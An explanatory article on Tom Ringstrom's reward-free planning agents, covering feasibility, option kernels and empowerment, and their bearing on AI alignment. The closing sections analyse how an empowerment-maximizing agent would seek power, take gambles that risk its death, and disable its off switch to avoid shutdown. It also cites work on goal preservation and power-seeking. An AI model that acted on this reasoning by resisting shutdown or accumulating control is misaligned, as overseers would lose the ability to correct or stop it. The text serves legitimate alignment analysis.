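# Tom Ringstrom on reward-free agents and AI alignment

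## The reward-based picture of agents and Ringstrom's alternative

Thomas J. Ringstrom is a computer scientist who works on mathematical models of agents, which are natural or artificial systems that plan and act towards goals. Researchers usually model agents using reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Ringstrom's agents receive no reward and plan towards goals directly. Some also choose their goals, based on how much control each goal would leave them over their own future. These models are relevant to researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, because much of their theory concerns agents that maximize reward or something close to it.

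### States, actions, reward and value

Suppose a honey badger lives in a small world with three *states*: a burrow, a patch of grass next to it, and a tree with honey beyond the grass. At each step the badger picks an *action*, "left" or "right". The ground is slippery, so a move works four times in five and otherwise leaves the badger where it was. The *world-model*, also called a *transition kernel*, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

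A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. For example, it might assign 10 to reaching the tree and −1 to each attempted move. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes its total reward by following a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state.

The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. From the grass, the badger needs 1.25 attempts on average to reach the tree, so the value there is 10 − 1.25, or 8.75. From the burrow it needs 2.5 attempts, and the value is 7.5. In a larger world nobody can get the answer by counting attempts. Reinforcement learning relies instead on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbors:

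V(x) = maxₐ [ r(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′) ]

Here r(x, a) is the expected reward for action a in state x, and P is the world-model. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the average value of the states it may lead to. For the burrow this is −1 + 0.8 × 8.75 + 0.2 × 7.5, which is 7.5 again. Many versions also use a discount factor to shrink rewards that lie further in the future. To act well, an agent with the correct state values only needs to pick the action with the largest bracketed sum.

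### The reward hypothesis, and why it matters for alignment

A badger that wants honey fits this scheme easily. The *reward hypothesis*, which goes back to the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of in the same way, as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) describes the hypothesis as an assumption underlying much work in the field.

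The hypothesis holds only under exact, nontrivial conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) summarizes a proof of these conditions by Michael Bowling and colleagues. The proof treats a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes, and shows that a reward function that depends only on the current state and action can capture the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. The first axiom, completeness, requires a person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that justice and happiness have no common scale violates it, and no reward function can represent that person's view. Another axiom, independence, excludes certain attitudes to risk that many people have. Abel and colleagues do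 not reject reward, but they want researchers to know what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals.

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a bolder claim in *Reward is enough*, about what maximizing reward can produce. They proposed that all the abilities of general intelligence help an agent accumulate reward, so an agent that maximizes reward in a rich enough world would acquire them. The reward hypothesis, by contrast, is about what rewards can express.

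If every purpose has a matching reward function, then much of alignment consists of finding the right function and getting the agent to maximize it. But if some purposes have no matching function, a designer who writes a reward function for one of them has changed the purpose before the agent acts.

Predictions about what AI systems will do rely on the same picture. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument for agents able to rewrite themselves and looked for cases where it fails. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent's value function anticipates the effects of self-modification and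 evaluates the future by the agent's present utility function (the rule by which the agent scores outcomes). Otherwise the agent may, for example, swap its goal for one that is easier to satisfy. So the conclusion depends on how the agent computes value. Results of this kind plausibly apply to advanced AI if reward is enough for general intelligence, but the arguments would have to be reworked for capable agents that run on something else.

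### Ringstrom's complaint about reward

In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) give their honey badger a harder task. It has to bring honey and flowers to a friend on the far side of a mountain range. A locked door blocks the pass, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The smell of honey or flowers would wake the bear, so the badger must get the key before collecting either. The badger also becomes dehydrated as it walks and will die unless it drinks at the lake.

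The value of honey in this world depends on the badger's situation. Picking it up before the badger has the key ruins the plan. Afterwards, honey is half of the delivery, but if the badger is too thirsty, the detour to fetch it would be fatal. A reward function that assigned a value to each situation separately would need a number for every combination of place, thirst and items in hand. With 100 squares, 10 levels of thirst and three yes-or-no facts (key, honey, flowers), there are 8,000 combinations. Adding body temperature in 10 steps makes 80,000. Ringstrom and Schrater write that reward functions are difficult to define in worlds with this many variables, and that rewards tie what the agent knows to a fixed measure of worth, so value functions are "brittle if the reward or world-model changes".

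A designer doesn't have to fill in 80,000 numbers. They can assign a reward of 1 to the delivery, a negative reward to death and zero to everything else, and the best policy will fetch the key first even though the key itself earns no reward. Ringstrom and Schrater are aware of such *sparse* rewards and object to them mostly on computational grounds. The value function still has to cover every combination, and they know of no method that solves the pieces of a sparse-reward problem separately (reach the lake, reach the key) and then adds up their values to get the true value of the whole journey. They also believe that the reward hypothesis hinders progress on this problem. Neither their remark about the literature nor this opinion shows that a sparse reward misdescribes what the badger has to do.

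The other half of the complaint, which is more interesting for safety, concerns what a value function leaves out. Suppose the earlier example with the burrow, the grass and the tree also has a road that leads straight from the burrow to the honey. Crossing takes one attempt and has a reward of −1. It succeeds 85 percent of the time; otherwise a car kills the badger, which ends the episode with no further reward. The value of the road is −1 + 0.85 × 10, or 7.5, the same as the value of the slippery path. The slippery path always gets the badger to the honey but takes two and a half attempts on average, while the road is quick but kills the badger about one time in seven. A reward maximizer has no preference between them, and the value of 7.5 doesn't show how they differ. According to SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 6*, a summary by the event's organizers, Ringstrom said in a December 2025 talk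 that value functions are "scorecards" that compress information about where and when things happen into one number.

A designer can attach a penalty to death. With a penalty of 90, a road that kills the badger 1.5 percent of the time now has the same value as the safe path. The penalty sets an exchange rate between honey and death, so some level of risk will always make the two routes equal in value. Defenders of reward can fairly answer that this is what a trade-off is, and that any agent facing risk has to make one. The complaint still holds for inspection, because a person who sees only the values cannot tell whether the agent is about to choose the safe 7.5 or the one that risks death.

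Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their criticism of value functions does not always apply. If moves never fail and each step costs the same, the value of a state with a single goal is just the length of the shortest path, which shows whether and when the agent will arrive. In a risky world, one can still recover the missing information by running the reward maximizer's policy forward through the world-model and calculating when and where it first hits a rewarded or penalized state. They object that this takes a second round of computation for every policy, and that the value function contributes nothing to the result. Their own equations yield the probabilities of where and when a plan will succeed or fail as part of finding the plan.

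*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) gives an older example, later quoted in the forum post *Reward is not necessary*, of a video game in which the player can carry at most 999 coins. An agent that treats wealth as one of several reward totals keeps adding to the total without representing the limit. Ringstrom's agent treats wealth as a state with its own rules of change, so its model includes the cap, and the coins remain available to spend on a later task. The example counts against designs that model wealth purely as reward, but less against reinforcement learning in general, because a designer can include the number of coins in the state and still use reward.

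A more basic question is where rewards come from. Ringstrom and Schrater note that a reinforcement learning agent cannot work out why the signals it responds to should matter. They concede that replacing rewards with goals and constraints seems only to move the problem, because one can ask why those should matter too. They answer that an agent can justify its goals by *empowerment*, a measure of how much its choices can determine its observable future. In response to *Reward is enough*, they grant that reward maximization could in principle lead a neural network to develop the kind of structure they derive by hand, but they doubt that it is enough to explain why anything is worth pursuing.

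### The public record, 2022 to 2025

Ringstrom had already published on planning, including a 2020 paper with M. Hasanbeig and A. Abate, but *Reward is not Necessary*, from November 2022, was his first paper to make the case against reward in its title. Its abstract offers, as a proof of principle, a flexible, self-preserving agent that has no reward signal and does not maximize reward. The agent has a simulated physiology and can enter an *absorbing state*, which no action can leave and which represents death. It picks the goals that would most increase its empowerment.

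An agent that preserves itself without reward shows that reward is not necessary for self-preservation. This does not refute the reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can express any goal. In fact, *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) had already shown that the problem of staying alive reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a specific reward function. Ringstrom's later titles and abstracts go further than "not necessary", and it is these later claims that conflict with the two hypotheses.

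Ringstrom revised the paper three times, within days of the first posting and then in September and November 2023. The original subtitle was *a Compositional Self-Preserving Agent for Life-Long Learning*, and the later one has *Modular & Compositional*. The abstract changed more than the title. In 2022 it led with the self-preserving agent and the equations that drive it. By the fourth version, it led with the argument about many variables. Combinations of states multiply as an agent learns about more of the world, and any weighting of rewards over them would have to encode what is good and bad before the agent had experienced it.

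Ringstrom also completed a doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota that year, again under the main title *Reward Is Not Necessary*, and had a first formal contact with AI safety. From June to September 2023 Ringstrom was a fellow of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a research initiative that applies insights from the study of natural intelligence to AI risk. Nora and Dusan, who ran the fellowship, report in *Retrospective* that it took 18 fellows, typically late-stage doctoral students or postdocs from outside AI alignment, and 11 mentors from within the field. Ringstrom's project, which has the most recognizably alignment-related subject of any item in the record, was a mathematical model of how an agent might optimize a policy to deceive an observer, with a possible link to empowerment.

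Ringstrom made a stronger claim in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, a workshop poster at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The poster argued that reward maximization is insufficient for agents that keep finding new things to do, because the control problems they face are too complex. Ringstrom's June 2025 paper with Paul Schrater, also of the University of Minnesota, contains the fullest published version of the planning theory. In it, they go further and argue that reward maximization conflicts with building plans out of reusable parts and with being able to read off what a plan will do. The December 2025 talk, the last in SensorimotorAI's series of RL Debates, presented this paper.

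Very little of this work addresses alignment directly. The abstracts of the 2022 paper and the 2023 poster do not mention it, and neither does the organizers' summary of the talk. Ringstrom and Schrater give AI safety one sentence in the introduction to the 2025 paper. They note that safety researchers want to verify how AI systems behave across entire world-models, and infer that this calls for plans whose consequences people can interpret.

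Ringstrom's plainest statement on the subject is in the late 2025 version of a personal website. There Ringstrom reports taking part in MATS, which describes itself as a research and educational program that connects scholars with mentors in alignment and neighboring fields. Ringstrom presents the work as a contribution to "guaranteed safe AI", a call for algorithms that can verify, at least probabilistically, that an agent's policy meets its task and safety constraints. Ringstrom also describes a current project on agents whose underlying decision theory people can change at test time, after the agents have been built, so that they need not always use expected value. The site has nothing on shutdown or power-seeking.

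## Specifying goals and constraints without a reward function

Ringstrom and Schrater replace the reward function with two functions that return probabilities. The *goal function* f_g(x, a) is the probability that the agent meets its goal by taking action a in state x. The *constraint function* f_c(x, a) is the probability that the agent violates no constraint by taking that action, so 1 means the action is safe and 0 means it is certain to violate a constraint. These two functions define a task, together with the states, the actions and the world-model.

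The planner works out the task's *feasibility*, κ, which is the probability of reaching the goal before violating any constraint:

κ(x) = maxₐ [ f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

Here f_g and f_c stand for their values at state x and action a. The first term is the chance that the agent meets the goal now without violating a constraint. The second is the chance that it neither meets the goal nor violates a constraint now, but succeeds later from whichever state it lands in. Their sum is the chance of success after action a, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. If several actions tie, the agent uses a second equation to pick the one that reaches the goal soonest on average. The feasibility equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for value, which leaves open whether feasibility is reward under another name.

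In the earlier example, the badger can get from its burrow to the honey by a slippery path or a dangerous road. The path has no dangers and the badger can retry every failed move, so the path's feasibility is 1. The road has an f_c of 0.85 and a feasibility of 0.85. The feasibility equation therefore gives the two routes different values, whereas the reward function gave both a value of 7.5.

To solve the equation, a computer starts with a guess for κ in every state and substitutes it into the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that this procedure always converges, but warn that only a start from zero ensures that the result is the true probability. For example, in a sealed room with no danger and no way out, the equation only requires κ to equal itself, so a computer that starts from a guess of 1 will wrongly report that a trapped badger is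 certain to get its honey.

### Separate records of success and failure

Feasibility is still a single number, so a κ of 0.85 doesn't show when the badger will arrive or what happens if it doesn't. Ringstrom and Schrater make much the same complaint about value functions. To address this limitation of κ, they also compute a more detailed object.

An *option* is a policy together with a rule for when it ends, such as "walk to the tree and stop there". Its *state-time option kernel* gives the probability of the option ending in each state at each time, with separate parts for success and failure. For the slippery path, the success part gives a probability of 0.64 that the badger reaches the tree in exactly two steps, 0.256 in exactly three, and so on, and the failure part is empty. For the road, the success part has a single entry of 0.85 after one step, and the failure part has 0.15 for death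 on the first attempt. The success part always adds up to κ and the failure part to 1 − κ.

An option also ends in failure if the agent enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. This rule ensures that every possible run ends somewhere in the kernel. But it also counts a badger as a failure whether it is stuck but unharmed or has burned to death, so a person has to check which states the failures occurred in to find the risk of death.

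The kernel contains enough information to calculate the discounted reward of an option up to its end. Suppose the badger can take a short route that succeeds with probability 0.8 at step 3, or a long one that succeeds with probability 0.95 at step 9. On either route, the only way to fail is a fire at step 2. A conventional agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

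| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 at step 3 | 0.95 at step 9 |
| Fire | 0.2 at step 2 | 0.05 at step 2 |
| Feasibility | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Discounted reward, no fire penalty | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Discounted reward, fire penalty of 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The feasibility agent picks the long route. The reward agent picks the short one because its expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58, compared with 0.95 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.37 for the long route. It would switch to the long route if the penalty for fire exceeded about 1.8, or, with no penalty, if the discount factor were above about 0.97. So a designer can get the safer route from a reward function, but has to choose the penalty and discount factor carefully, and neither is a property of the fire.

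The feasibility agent's choice isn't always right either, since somebody in a hurry might reasonably accept the extra risk. Ringstrom and Schrater's equations use time only to break ties, so the agent would take a million-step route if its chance of success were 0.951. A designer can add a clock to the state and make lateness a constraint. With a deadline at step 5, the long route's feasibility falls to zero.

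### Chaining kernels and splitting large problems

Kernels are useful for planning because two of them combine into a third. If η₁ and η₂ are the kernels of two options, the kernel for doing one after the other is

η₁₂(z, t | x) = Σ_y Σ_s η₂(z, t − s | y) η₁(y, s | x)

The probability that two options run in sequence end at place z at a given time is a sum over every place y and time s at which the first option may end. Each term is the probability of that ending multiplied by the probability that the second option gets from y to z in the time remaining. Suppose the badger takes the short route and then a second option that succeeds with probability 0.9 after four more steps and otherwise ends in a fire after one. The pair succeeds at step 7 with probability 0.72. It ends in a fire at step 2 with probability 0.2 and at step 4 with probability 0.08. The calculation keeps the probabilities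 of success and failure separate for a chain of any length.

Ringstrom and Schrater contrast this with the *successor representation*, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state under a policy. Successor representations make it easy to recalculate values when the rewards change, but two of them don't chain together into a third, and visit counts don't distinguish success from failure.

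Even with chaining, a kernel for the badger's whole world would have to cover all 8,000 combinations of square, thirst and items. Ringstrom and Schrater instead give position, thirst and items a small model each, and connect the models with an *affordance function*, which specifies how an action in one system affects the others. Drinking at the lake restores the badger's water, and picking up the key changes "has key" from 0 to 1. Most actions have only default effects, making the badger a little thirstier and leaving its items the same.

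Their *decomposition theorem* gives the kernel for the whole world as a product:

η(z′, x′, t | z, x) = ξ(t | z, x) · ρ(x′ | x, t) · Πₖ ρₖ(z′ₖ | zₖ, t)

x is the badger's position, and the z's are its thirst, items and so on. The factor ξ is the probability that the option ends at time t, either because the badger arrives or because something goes wrong in any of the systems. The other factors predict the state of each system after t steps. Given how long an option lasts, the planner can predict the badger's thirst without tracking which squares it crossed. The planner therefore needs models with 100, 10 and 8 states instead of one with 8,000, although it has to solve a separate problem for each goal. Including body temperature adds 10 states to these separate models, whereas it would multiply the size of the single model by 10.

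The theorem also shows why the kernels need to include times. Suppose the trip to the lake takes six steps with probability 0.7 and eight with probability 0.3, and the badger has enough water for seven. The badger dies of thirst three times in ten, even though the average trip takes only 6.6 steps.

The split is exact under four conditions:

- The world-model consists of separate systems joined by affordance functions.
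- The goal and constraint functions also divide up by system, so that the chance of violating no constraint anywhere is the product of the chances in each system.
- The goal of each option depends only on the badger's position and action, not on its thirst or items.
- The option causes only default effects until it reaches its goal. The planner ensures this by treating squares that would trigger anything else as off limits.

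Many worlds don't meet these conditions. If thirst slowed a badger down, it would affect the badger's position throughout the trip, and the planner would have to divide the world into *regions*, one for each walking speed, and plan across them. Ringstrom and Schrater's theory allows for regions, but the more of them a world has, the less work the theorem saves.

The planner then searches through sequences of options, predicting the full state after each one and dropping any branch that cannot succeed. It can also solve one part of the task in isolation, which Ringstrom and Schrater call *sublimation*. They prove that the isolated part is at least as feasible as the whole task. For example, if the order of steps alone rules out delivering the honey, because the badger picked up the honey before the key, then the badger can't deliver it from any square or at any level of thirst. But even if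 the order of steps allows delivery, the whole task may still be infeasible because water is too far away.

### The honey badger's delivery

The main demonstration is the badger's delivery to its friend across the mountains. Ringstrom and Schrater place the badger in a gridworld with fires, where each move goes in the intended direction 95 percent of the time. A rule about the order in which the badger's items may change requires it to get the key first, and fire and dehydration are constraints. Ringstrom and Schrater also show two of the branches that the planner rejects. In one, the badger is certain to die. In the other, a choice by the badger makes the delivery impossible under the task's rules, and the planner uses the isolated solution to reject the branch.

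The best plan completes the delivery with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. Ringstrom and Schrater use these numbers to demonstrate verification. Before the badger sets out, a person can see that it will probably fail and which option in the sequence carries which risk. The example is less encouraging as a demonstration of safe behavior. Waiting by the lake forever would have a feasibility of zero, so an agent that maximizes feasibility sets out on a trip that fails seven times in ten. Somebody has to add a separate rule to stop it, such as "do nothing if the chance of a violation is above 1 percent".

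Suppose one plan reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a fire, while another reaches it with probability 0.55 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck but unharmed. Maximizing κ selects the first plan because it treats all failures alike. The kernels contain the information a designer needs to prefer the second, but the maximization does not use it.

### Money as a state

Goals and constraints also make it easier to ask for a limited amount of something. In Ringstrom's 2022 coin example, money is a state with a ceiling rather than a sum to increase, so a goal can specify a particular amount. The goal function for "hold 10 coins" equals 1 once the player has 10, and the option ends then.

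The 2025 paper uses money in this way in a longer task. The agent earns a dollar each round by driving passengers from two hotels to the airport. It needs ten dollars to get into a club where its friends are, and has no use for an eleventh. Each round has three sub-goals, so earning the money takes 30 steps, and a planner that considers three options at every step faces 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences. If it adds a full round as a fourth option, it needs only ten steps and faces 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences. Ringstrom and Schrater warn that a planner restricted to such shortcuts may miss the solution to other problems.

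### Verification and guaranteed safe AI

The safety argument for these models is that people could check an agent's plans before it carries them out. Suppose a regulator requires the chance of a fatal accident to stay below 1 percent. An inspector could check this with a kernel, which lists the events the agent may cause and their probabilities. A value function doesn't provide this information, as the two routes worth 7.5 showed. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that this kind of checking could extend to long plans in large worlds because kernels can be chained together and split up.

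They cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The guarantee rests on three components: a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. This closely matches the feasibility models, where the transition kernel P is the world-model, the constraint function and a maximum acceptable risk form the specification, and the failure part of the option kernel provides the number to check.

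Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA that pursues mathematical guarantees of this kind. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved too fast for specialized models to be worth funding. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme has moved £18 million from training such models to tools for modelling and verification, and is starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

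A guarantee of this sort depends on the accuracy of the world-model. Suppose a route has 20 steps beside a fire, and the model puts the chance of falling in at 1 percent per step, which gives an 82 percent chance of getting past. If the true figure is 2 percent per step, the actual chance is 67 percent, and nothing in the kernel reveals the error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses this by allowing for a set of world-models and by calling for conservative predictions of possible effects where feasible. Ringstrom and Schrater's equations use a single world-model with exact probabilities, so they have no such margin for error.

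Someone also has to choose the right goals and constraints. A constraint function equals 1 wherever the designer has not marked a danger. If nobody thought to protect the friend's garden, the badger may trample it on the way, and the kernel will still record a success. Reward functions have the same gap when a designer forgets a penalty. Feasibility removes the need to set an exchange rate between honey and fire, but the designer still has to think of the fire. Ammann expects this problem to become more prominent as AI takes over proving things, because trust will then rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The programme is looking for tools to reveal hidden assumptions and monitors to check during operation whether the world still fits the model.

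### Limits of the method

Ringstrom and Schrater list three unsolved technical problems. The first is that maximizing feasibility leads to overly cautious policies, which can defeat the agent's larger purpose. For example, if the badger has water for seven steps, it must choose between the two routes in the table. The planner computes the policy for each goal from positions alone, and not thirst, so it prepares only the long route, which takes nine steps. The badger dies on the way. The short route would have worked four times in five, but the planner can find it only if it also has options for stopping at squares along that route. Ringstrom and Schrater say that they are working on options with a better calibrated level of risk.

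The second problem is that the number of sequences to search can grow exponentially, and it grows fastest when systems change by themselves. In another of their examples, an agent that overheats in one region and freezes in another has to detour into the cold to survive the trip to its goal. No landmark marks the place to turn around, so the planner needs an option for every square to be sure of finding the plan. With 100 squares, there are a million possible sequences of three options. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that a much smaller set of options is enough when everything except the agent's position stays constant until the agent acts on it, as with keys and flowers. Even then, a task with many items can have too many sequences to search.

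The third concerns chance. The planner fixes the order of the options in advance, so if the badger slips several times and reaches the key late and thirsty, it can correct its steps within the current option but can't decide to visit the lake next. When outcomes are uncertain, Ringstrom and Schrater have no method for computing optimal *closed-loop* plans, in which the next option depends on how the last one turned out. The badger's 0.3 is therefore for its best fixed sequence. A badger that could choose its next option as it went would do at least as well, and perhaps much better.

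All of these demonstrations use small gridworlds and give the planner its world-models in advance. They do not show that an agent could learn a model that divides up so neatly. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest training neural networks to represent the world in this form, and they doubt that current networks would discover it through reward maximization alone. On a personal website, Ringstrom predicts that the next wave of advanced AI will come from better search through neural networks' internal representations. To verify such a system with option kernels, researchers would first have to find out what its internal states represent and which count as violations.

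## Self-preservation, power-seeking and empowerment

The feasibility planner needs somebody to give it a goal, but Ringstrom's self-preserving agent chooses its own goals by empowerment. Its safety therefore depends largely on what raises and lowers its empowerment.

### Measuring control in bits

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the concept, defines empowerment as the *channel capacity* between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it means the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can reliably carry. Here the agent's actions are the message and the world is the line. In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in state x over its next n actions is

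𝔈ₙ(x) = max [ H(X′) − H(X′ | A) ]

A is the sequence of n actions and X′ is the state it leads to. H(X′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about where the agent will end up, and H(X′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning which actions it took. The difference is the *mutual information* between actions and outcome. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequence.

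If each action has only one possible outcome, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to log₂ N, where N is the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. An agent with 8 reachable outcomes has 3 bits. A key that doubles them to 16 adds 1 bit. A dead agent has the same outcome whatever it does, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Randomness in the outcomes of actions lowers an agent's empowerment. If two levers each reliably open their own door, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment, but if the wrong door opens one time in five, it has only about 0.28 bits.

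The formula includes only the agent's abilities and how the world responds to them, with no goal or reward. It also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good, so eight harmful outcomes give the same 3 bits as eight good ones, provided the agent can tell the eight apart.

### Valence and the choice of plans

Ringstrom calls the gain or loss in empowerment from a plan or event its *valence*. According to SensorimotorAI's summary of the December 2025 talk, Ringstrom gave the example of losing a passport. The panic that follows is a sudden collapse in what the traveler can still do, such as attend events or return home, and explaining it doesn't require a negative reward signal. If the loss cuts 64 possible futures to 8, its valence is −3 bits.

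An agent can value an object in the same way, by comparing two situations that differ only in whether it has the object. For a whole plan, Ringstrom and Schrater give this rule:

μ* = argmax_μ E[ 𝔈ₙ(G | s_μ) − 𝔈ₙ(G | s) ]

Here s is the agent's present state, including its thirst and possessions, and μ is a plan, which is a sequence of options. The *goal kernel* G predicts where and when each option will leave the agent. The agent uses G to predict the state s_μ in which a plan will end and to calculate its empowerment there, then subtracts its present empowerment. E is the average over the possible endings, and the agent picks the plan with the highest average. Since present empowerment is the same for every plan, this amounts to picking the plan with the highest expected empowerment at its end.

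Calculating empowerment over options rather than single steps lets the agent look much further ahead. With five actions, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences of 30 steps, far too many to compare. With five options that take ten steps each, a sequence of three options covers the same 30 steps, and there are only 125 such sequences.

Ringstrom and Schrater compare two copies of a gridworld, one where the agent has the key to a door and one where it doesn't, and map how much empowerment the key adds on each square. When they count single steps, the key adds empowerment only near the door, because elsewhere the agent can't reach the door within three steps. When they count options, the key adds empowerment across the whole grid, so even an agent far from the door can work out that the key is worth having.

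### The self-preserving agent

Ringstrom's 2022 agent has a body, and it eventually dies, entering an absorbing state, unless it finds and carries out plans that prevent this. Its objective has no term that penalizes dying, but according to the paper's abstract, choosing plans by empowerment gain means that the agent "will seek freedom and avoid internal death-states".

Suppose the honey badger can reach eight places when it has plenty of water, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. When it is thirsty, it can reach three of them alive and would die on the way to the other five. If the model has a single death state, the thirsty badger has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. A drink is therefore worth 1 bit, so the badger has a reason to visit the lake before it is in immediate danger. Once the lake is out of reach, every plan ends in the death state and the badger's empowerment is zero.

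Earlier empowerment agents also avoided death without being penalized for it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) treats tasks such as balancing a pole, where a failure leaves the system with zero empowerment. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent in a world of blocks picks up a block because holding it gives it more options. It later places the block across a stream of lava, which creates a bridge, although nobody gave it the goal of crossing. It also stays alive, because a dead agent can't affect anything. This agent calculates its empowerment over sequences of 15 actions but chooses only one step at a time. Ringstrom's agent evaluates whole plans, and those plans account for its bodily needs.

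The result depends on how the designer models death. If the model records where the badger died, the five fatal journeys count as five different outcomes, and the thirsty badger has 3 bits, just like the healthy one. It then no longer gains anything by drinking. Looking further ahead would help, since only a living badger can go on to further outcomes. But an agent that looks a finite distance ahead still misses dangers beyond that point, such as a poison that acts after the last option it considers.

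A living agent can also have zero empowerment. In the key-and-door example, the agent without the key can perform only one task, so its empowerment over options is zero, and by that measure alone it is no better off than if it were dead.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) raises a related problem for other reward-free agents, those that try to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. These agents avoid death in experiments because the experimenters model it as a state where nothing changes. Real bodies decay, which produces more variety, so death ought to attract these agents unless they already distinguish themselves from their surroundings. Empowerment largely escapes this objection. Decay makes H(X′) large, but a dead agent's choices don't influence the decay, so H(X′ | A) is just as large and the difference between them is still zero.

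### The gamble

An agent that avoids death when nothing else is at stake may still risk it for a gain in empowerment. The plan-selection rule lets us calculate how much risk it will take. The numbers below follow from the formula, but Ringstrom and Schrater do not make this argument.

Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment and can keep them by staying where it is. It can also take a gamble that leaves it with 6 bits with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills it. The gamble's expected empowerment is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0, or 3.6 bits. This is more than 3, so the agent accepts a 40 percent chance of death. It would accept any chance below 50 percent.

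If the agent received five similar offers to double its bits, it would take them all. Its expected empowerment would rise to about 7.5 bits, but its chance of surviving all five gambles would be under 8 percent.

An agent with e bits of empowerment will accept a risk of death of up to g / (e + g) to gain g more bits. To double its possible outcomes, which adds one bit, an agent with 3 bits will accept a risk of up to one in four, and an agent with 9 bits up to one in ten. So the more empowerment an agent has, the less risk it will accept for the same gain. An agent with no empowerment has nothing to lose by this measure and will take any risk for any gain, which is worrying if its empowerment is low because people have confined it.

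"Self-preserving" is therefore a fair description of how the agent behaves when it gives up little by staying safe, but it doesn't mean that the agent puts survival first. People also risk their lives for freedom, so this need not be a flaw in a model of natural agents. For an artificial agent, a designer could use the option kernels to rule out every plan whose chance of death exceeds some limit. The designer could also change the rule for handling risk. An agent that judged each plan by its worst outcome would compare 3 bits with 0 and decline. Ringstrom's current project, on agents whose decision theory people can change after building them, would allow for rules like this.

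### Power-seeking and shutdown

The usual worry about power-seeking is that an AI system with some other goal will acquire resources and resist interference because this helps with almost any goal. An agent that maximizes empowerment pursues control over the future for its own sake. A password, a budget or a second robot body can each add to the outcomes it can bring about, and the formula counts them regardless of who owns them. The agent also never has enough. An agent that needs ten dollars to get into a club has no use for an eleventh, but an empowerment maximizer gains another bit every time its number of possible outcomes doubles.

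Some researchers regard this drive as desirable. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) uses empowerment maximization as a concrete version of Nietzsche's will to power and considers whether it could lead agents to care for themselves and others. But the plan-selection rule counts only the agent's own empowerment, so the agent would have no reason to help other people unless doing so widened its own options.

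If people switch the agent off for good, its actions no longer affect anything, so its empowerment is zero, as in death. Suppose a plan would leave the agent with 3 bits of empowerment, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off first. Its expected empowerment is then 2.7 bits. Disabling the switch at the start would raise this to 3 bits, so the agent will do so if it can, unless the act itself reduces its empowerment by at least 0.3 bits. By the same formula, the agent loses no empowerment from a pause if it expects to wake up with the same options.

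Removing reward therefore does not by itself remove the incentive to resist shutdown, and making empowerment the objective builds that incentive in. The planner from the previous section has less of this incentive. It may avoid being switched off while it is working, since that would stop it from reaching its goal, but it has no reason to stay on once the goal is met. A designer can also mark tampering with the off switch as a constraint violation. The same constraint could limit the plans an empowerment maximizer chooses from, but somebody would have to add it.

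Neither Ringstrom and Schrater's paper nor the summary of the 2025 talk discusses shutdown or power-seeking, and no public statement by Ringstrom on either subject was found. The argument here is based only on the formula.

The best-known result about reward maximizers is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have such symmetries. Some reward functions are exceptions. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three rooms or switched off, and a designer draws a reward for each of the four endings at random from the same distribution. Being off has the highest reward one time in four, and the agent then accepts shutdown.

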